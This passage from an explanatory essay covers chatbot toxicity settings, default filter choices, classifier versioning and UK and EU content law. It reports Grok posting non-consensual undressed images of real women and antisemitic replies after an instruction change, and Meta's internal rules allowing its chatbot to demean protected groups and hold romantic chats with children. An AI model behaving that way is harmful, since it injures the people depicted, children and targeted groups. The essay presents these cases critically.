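Suppose she saw two replies, with insult scores of 0.6 and 0.1. If she rated the first at 10 and the second at 90, her sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If she gave the opposite ratings, it is 0.15. Her score therefore partly reflects her taste, but it also depends on which replies she saw. If every reply scored 0.1, her sensitivity would be 0.1 even if she hated them all. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure or Perspective's biases as well as real sensitivity.

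The researchers ran each method three times on 200 prompts, using a small Llama model.

| Method | When it acts | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a safety instruction and examples to the prompt | Before writing | 47.4% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity | During writing | 34.6% |
| Penalise words that a classifier rates as toxic | During writing | 33.6% |
| Pick the closest of several replies, treating categories separately | After writing | 31.2% |
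| Steer towards a polite version of the model and away from a toxic one | During writing | 28.9% |
| Pick the closest of several replies, allowing for related categories | After writing | 28.5% |
| Rewrite the prompt in more neutral words | Before writing | 28.4% |

The distance can shrink without the software adapting to anyone. If most people's favourite replies are mild, making every reply milder will bring most replies closer to the target. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore checked whether each user's scores fell most in the categories to which that user was most sensitive. For the method with the largest reduction, the match was close to what they would expect from randomly assigned profiles. That method also did worst on a test of general knowledge. Penalising toxic words, adjusting the model's internal activity and choosing among finished replies all matched individual users' sensitivities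 better.

The study is more informative about making a chatbot stricter than about loosening it. The safety instruction, the neutral rewriting and the penalty on toxic words are likely to make replies milder, whatever the user's profile. The methods that choose among finished replies could pick a cruder one for a tolerant user, but only if the model had already written one.

The benefits also varied between groups. The added instruction worked well for White and mixed-race users, while penalising toxic words gave large reductions for Asian and Hispanic users. Rewriting the prompt moved replies further from the ones mixed-race users had preferred. The groups differed in size, so the ranking of methods within any one group is uncertain.

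A toxicity setting can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. For example, when the researchers asked "Is Islam a peaceful religion?", the unmodified model focused on conquest and conflict. For a user sensitive to attacks on identity, the version that penalised toxic words wrote about compassion and tolerance instead. The distance for identity attacks fell by 98%, but the user also got a different account of a contested subject. Readers can click to see a hidden post, but a chatbot user can't compare the answer with the original unless the chatbot provides it.

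### OpenAI's adult mode

In early 2025, OpenAI was planning a "grown-up mode" that would allow some adult content in appropriate contexts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. OpenAI put this adult mode on indefinite hold in March 2026.

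Erotica about invented characters is one of the easiest cases for user choice, because the only reader has asked for it and it attacks nobody. But users can't decide for themselves whether they are old enough. If a million people under 18 used the service and the age check mistook 5% of them for adults, 50,000 could turn the setting on. In the Model Spec's terms, the age rule belongs at the system level, where OpenAI decides, even though users would choose whether to use the setting.

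The case for user choice also depends on the characters being invented. If a user asked for the same story about a classmate, the user's age and consent would not be enough to justify writing it.

### Grok's image settings

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X, caused this problem on a large scale with images of real people. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the altered pictures in the same threads. The women had not consented to these pictures, which anyone reading the threads could see and copy elsewhere.

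A toxicity threshold would have been of little use here, because "put her in a bikini" contains no insult or slur. A suitable rule has to depend on whether the picture shows a real person and whether she agreed to it.

On 9 January, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures of women there, but anyone willing to pay still could. Within a week, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user.

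Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Both concerned X's legal duties to assess and reduce risks to people, including those who had never used Grok. Opening an investigation is not a finding that X broke the law.

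## The default setting and who answers for it

Many viewers never choose a toxicity threshold, although the case for viewer-chosen thresholds assumes that they do. What these viewers see depends on the default. If a company offers a toxicity slider and starts everyone at 0.7, it has set the same standard for everyone who leaves the slider alone.

### How many people keep the default

People tend to keep whichever option is already selected. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. Columbia Business School's *Defaults are not same default* puts this shift at 27% for a choice between two options. That would fit an option that 63% of people choose when it is the default and 37% choose when the alternative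 is the default.

The effects of defaults vary widely around the average. White (2021) points out in *The Limits of Defaults* that recent studies have found smaller and less consistent effects. The direction of the default can matter too. In an organ-donation study that White describes, 79% of participants agreed to donate when they had to choose for themselves. Making donation the default raised that to 82%, while making non-donation the default lowered it to 42%.

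The closest evidence on content settings comes from a trial funded by Ofcom. In *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 UK adults signed up to a mock social network and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". The reduced feed was chosen by 24% of users when neither option was preselected, and by 15% when "All content types" was. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) also reports that 42% kept the reduced feed when it was the default.

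By these figures, about 150 of every 1,000 users would choose the reduced feed even if the company preselected the other one, and about 580 would reject it even if it were preselected. The remaining 270 would get whichever feed the company preselected. This is a rough estimate. It takes the 42% from a small follow-up experiment and assumes that nobody rejects an option just because the company preselected it.

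Trial participants saw the choice on screen when they signed up. On real services, people often have to look for it in a menu. Shakhina and colleagues cite an Ofcom survey in which only about a quarter of social media users said they had ever used content controls. That figure doesn't show how many people have changed a toxicity setting.

British broadband filters block pornography and other material for a whole household, and few customers have switched them on themselves. Sky launched its filter in November 2013, and a year later only 3% of existing customers had switched it on, according to Advanced Television's *Sky Broadband Shield now default* (2015). Sky later turned it on for customers who ignored a question about filtering. BBC's *Porn filters not widely used in UK says Ofcom* gives Sky's take-up as 30% to 40%, against 14% at TalkTalk, 12% at Virgin Media and 6% at BT, and names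 the automatic switch as the likely reason. The companies' customers may also differ, and a parent choosing for a household has different concerns from an adult choosing what to read.

### Strict, permissive, forced-choice and inferred defaults

A company can start everyone on a permissive setting, start everyone on a strict one, make each user choose before continuing, or infer a setting from what it knows about the user. The approach it picks affects who bears the consequences when a setting is wrong.

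Suppose that, if they thought about it, 300 of 1,000 users would want a strict filter and 700 a permissive one. Suppose also that 20% of those who start on the wrong setting change it, 10% of all users choose wrongly when forced to choose, and the company guesses the wrong setting for 20% of all users.

| Default | Want strict, have permissive | Want permissive, have strict | Total on the wrong setting |
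|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Strict | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| Forced choice | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Inferred | 48 | 112 | 160 |

With the permissive default, only 60 people change the setting, so 940 read the forum under a standard the company chose. Most of them happen to like it, but 240 see abuse they would rather avoid. A strict default leaves more people on the wrong setting, but it is still better if seeing an unwanted post is more than about 2.3 times as bad as missing a wanted one.

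The table covers only effects on viewers. A permissive default also harms the targets of abuse, because undecided readers come across hostile posts they would never have looked for. A strict default could keep those readers from seeing the false claim about Muslim pharmacists, much as Reddit's quarantines kept newcomers out of hostile subreddits. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who can turn the filter off. Its mistakes also harm speakers, particularly those whose dialect or reclaimed slurs a classifier wrongly flags, because most readers will never see their posts.

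Forced choice does best in this example because it asks everyone, but it also depends most on people understanding the question. In the trial by Shakhina and colleagues, only five people in the group with no default clicked "Learn more" to see what "sensitive content" meant. When the researchers put examples on the page itself, the share choosing the reduced feed rose from 24% to 29%. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) describes a later trial of more than 3,650 adults, in which over 70% chose to reduce their exposure when they could make more detailed choices. The trials aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a company can influence the answers without preselecting one. Forced choice also means that people who answer in a hurry bear the consequences of their mistakes.

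An inferred default shifts errors onto people who are unlike others of their age, group or reading habits. It is also the hardest default to notice, because two neighbours may see different versions of a thread without knowing that the company has guessed how much abuse each can tolerate. A system that starts every newcomer at the population median, as PRISM does, avoids this problem only because it gives them all the same standard.

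### Who is responsible for what

Suppose Leila's landlord has never opened the town forum's settings, and the default shows him the claim that Muslim pharmacists tamper with medicine. The company that runs the forum made that choice for him, and it is responsible even if it only left things as they were, because keeping an old setting is also a decision. Instagram, for example, sets everyone's sensitive content control to "Standard", which it describes as the level it had previously allowed.

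If the landlord instead picks the most permissive setting and reposts the claim to a group of property owners, he is responsible for reposting it, and the company is still responsible for offering that setting. If the claim broke the forum's fixed limit, no setting should have shown it to him.

Suppose he picks the strictest setting and the filter shows him the claim anyway, because the wording is polite. He asked not to see such posts, so the mistake isn't his. The forum is responsible for choosing the classifier and its threshold, and it could have tested both on its own comments. The supplier is responsible for how it trained the model and for telling customers where it fails.

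A stricter threshold hides more harmless posts, so the user's choice partly determines how many mistakes the classifier makes. Someone who selects "strict" accepts some of these mistakes, but she can accept an error rate only if somebody tells her what it is. If the filter hides harmless posts twice as often when her friends write in African American English, her choice of "strict" doesn't excuse that disparity.

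### "The user could have changed it"

A company criticised for its default may reply that users could have changed it. This is a fair answer to users who knew about the setting, understood it and could change it easily. Blaming a company just for having a default would be unreasonable, since every adjustable filter needs one.

But leaving a setting alone is weak evidence that someone agrees with it. In the trial by Shakhina and colleagues, participants browsed a feed of 24 posts and could then change their setting with one click. With no option preselected, 87% kept their first choice. People who started with "All content types" preselected were no more likely to switch, although the default had clearly influenced their first choice. Of everyone who kept their setting, only 48% said one reason was that it was right for them. The researchers suspect that some people had no strong preference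 between the two options.

In Ofcom's 2026 trial, 8,918 adults and children used a mock feed with protective settings for location sharing, contact suggestions and direct messages. About three-quarters opened the settings when a message prompted them to, and 92% of them left every setting as it was. People who changed nothing were less likely to understand what the settings did. Among adults, 64% of them understood correctly, compared with 76% of those who had changed something. Ofcom cautions that people may behave differently on a real platform, where their friends are present and the settings have consequences.

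The reply fails completely when the complaint comes from someone other than the viewer. Leila can't change her landlord's setting, and neither can a speaker whose harmless comment the landlord doesn't see because the default is strict. A company has to justify its default to them on other grounds, such as how much harm the filter prevents and how many harmless posts it hides.

### Publishing the setting and the reasons for it

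A company can't justify a default that nobody outside it knows about. At a minimum, it should publish the threshold or written rule that applies to people who haven't chosen a setting, and explain why it chose it. Users can't tell from the label "Standard" what they will see or why the company thinks that is the right amount.

Meta's chatbot rules show what a company can allow when it doesn't publish its standards. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages describing which chatbot replies the company considered acceptable. The rules allowed statements demeaning people for protected characteristics, and one reply listed as acceptable argued that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The rules also allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children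 after Reuters asked about them.

Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the company itself had set this standard for what its chatbot would write. The people the replies demeaned had no chance to object until a reporter obtained the document. A company that has to state such a rule in public also has to defend it, though publication doesn't guarantee better rules.

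### Keeping a record of changes

Retraining a model can change the effect of a published threshold even when the threshold stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving customers a change log or a way to stay on an earlier version. Jigsaw announced updates only in a group, and said it couldn't cover all of them there.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them offensively. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity test. Researchers who kept the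 old scores for the openings but used new ones for the models' continuations could make the models look less toxic than they were.

The same thing could happen to a news site that holds comments scoring above 0.8. After an update, it might publish comments it used to hold, even though nobody at the site had changed the threshold. If a reader then asked why the site had become more abusive, the editor might not know that anything had changed.

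Suppliers sometimes have good reason to update a model, since people invent new slurs and a bias may need correcting. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposes a standard information sheet for AI models, compares the first and fifth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. The first performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth treated identity terms more evenly. A customer who kept the first version would have kept that bias. The supplier should therefore number each version, describe what changed, and let customers test the new one before they switch.

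Sites that replace Perspective could face the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's free moderation service uses a name that always refers to its latest model, so the model behind it can change. As a better example, they point to an open-source tool for testing language models. Its contributors give a test a new version number, with a date and a description, whenever they make a change that affects results.

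A record also has to cover the instructions a model receives. In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies, including praise for Hitler. xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions since May, and many observers blamed a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. A few days later, xAI said instead that a code update, active for 16 hours, had restored old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. It said the underlying model was not the cause.

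Users hadn't chosen those instructions, and the published version didn't show which ones had caused the replies. A dated log of everything Grok received, including instructions that other software added, would have let outsiders check xAI's account.

### Error rates and appeals

A company should report its filter's error rate for each group at the default threshold, where most of the mistakes happen. An overall accuracy figure could hide a serious failure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. At almost any threshold, a filter based on those scores would leave Hindi speakers exposed to an insult that it blocked for English speakers.

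Jigsaw didn't document who Perspective's annotators were, so outsiders can measure how the scores differ between groups but can't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the texts caused the difference. But publishing more about annotators and the people who write the texts means holding more personal data about groups that are already vulnerable, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge.

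Speakers should also be able to appeal when a default hides their posts. In the strict-default example, 860 of the 1,000 users never change the setting, so one wrong score would hide a harmless comment from all of them, which is close to removing it. A successful appeal could restore the comment for everyone on the default and leave it hidden from people who had chosen to filter it. Targets need a way to complain as well, because a default that wrongly fails to hide an attack can show it to readers who never chose to see it.

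### UK law

British politicians and companies argued about filters for years before Parliament passed a law on adults' content settings. In 2013 the prime minister, David Cameron, said broadband customers should face an "unavoidable decision" about whether to turn filters on. Sky (2015) went further and announced that its filter would be on by default for new customers, because many more homes would then use it. Internet rights campaigners criticised the move. When Parliament debated the bill that became the Online Safety Act 2023, some members of the House of Lords wanted content controls for adults to be on by default, but the government preferred to have services offer users an early choice.

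Section 15 of the Act, in the part titled *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, reflects that preference. It applies to "Category 1" services, which include Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026). Where proportionate, these services must give adults features that make them less likely to encounter certain kinds of content or that warn them about it. They must also give registered adults the earliest possible opportunity to keep or change each feature's default setting, and this duty continues until the user decides.

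The Act doesn't specify whether a feature should start on or off, so someone who ignores the question keeps the setting the company chose. The Act also doesn't cover all toxic content. Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026) lists content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, abusive content, and content that incites hatred. Abuse counts here only if it targets a characteristic such as race, religion or disability, so these duties don't require a service to offer a filter for ordinary insults.

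Ofcom's draft code repeats the rule on defaults and proposes letting users avoid each kind of content or receive an alert about it. Services that ban all the listed content in their terms would not have to offer these controls. The exemption makes sense if they enforce the ban, but if they enforce it badly, users could still see hateful posts and have no such setting to hide them.

These user-empowerment duties don't apply yet. Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from 10 July to 2 October 2026. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that they will start only once the relevant code is in place, and that Ofcom has promised final versions by mid-2027 at the latest. According to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026), the draft guidance would give existing Category 1 services three months after Ofcom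 publishes the final guidance to complete a first assessment of how likely adults are to encounter the content.

### EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) focuses on what services disclose and which options they provide. Article 14 requires services to explain in their terms how they restrict users' content, including their use of algorithms and human review, and to tell users about significant changes to the terms. Services must also apply the restrictions carefully, objectively and proportionately. A company that retrains its classifier could change which posts it hides without changing its terms, so Article 14 may not give users the record of classifier versions they need.

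Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see. Platforms must explain the main factors behind the order and any options for changing them, but Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10* notes that they don't have to disclose every factor. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* says that a platform with several options must let users select and modify their preferred one at any time, in a place they can reach directly from the feed. The article makes an existing toxicity control easier to find if it affects the order of posts, but doesn't require a platform to create one.

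Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. A feed that moves posts down because it has learned what upsets a particular user would probably involve profiling, so the platform would need to offer an alternative. But the article doesn't make the alternative the default, and evidence from the British trials suggests many people would stay with whichever version they were given.

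The Act also gives speakers a right to reasons and a way to complain when a platform restricts their posts for being illegal or breaking its terms. A default filter can hide a post that is legal and follows the terms. A company might therefore argue that it owes the speaker no explanation, even if most readers never see the post.
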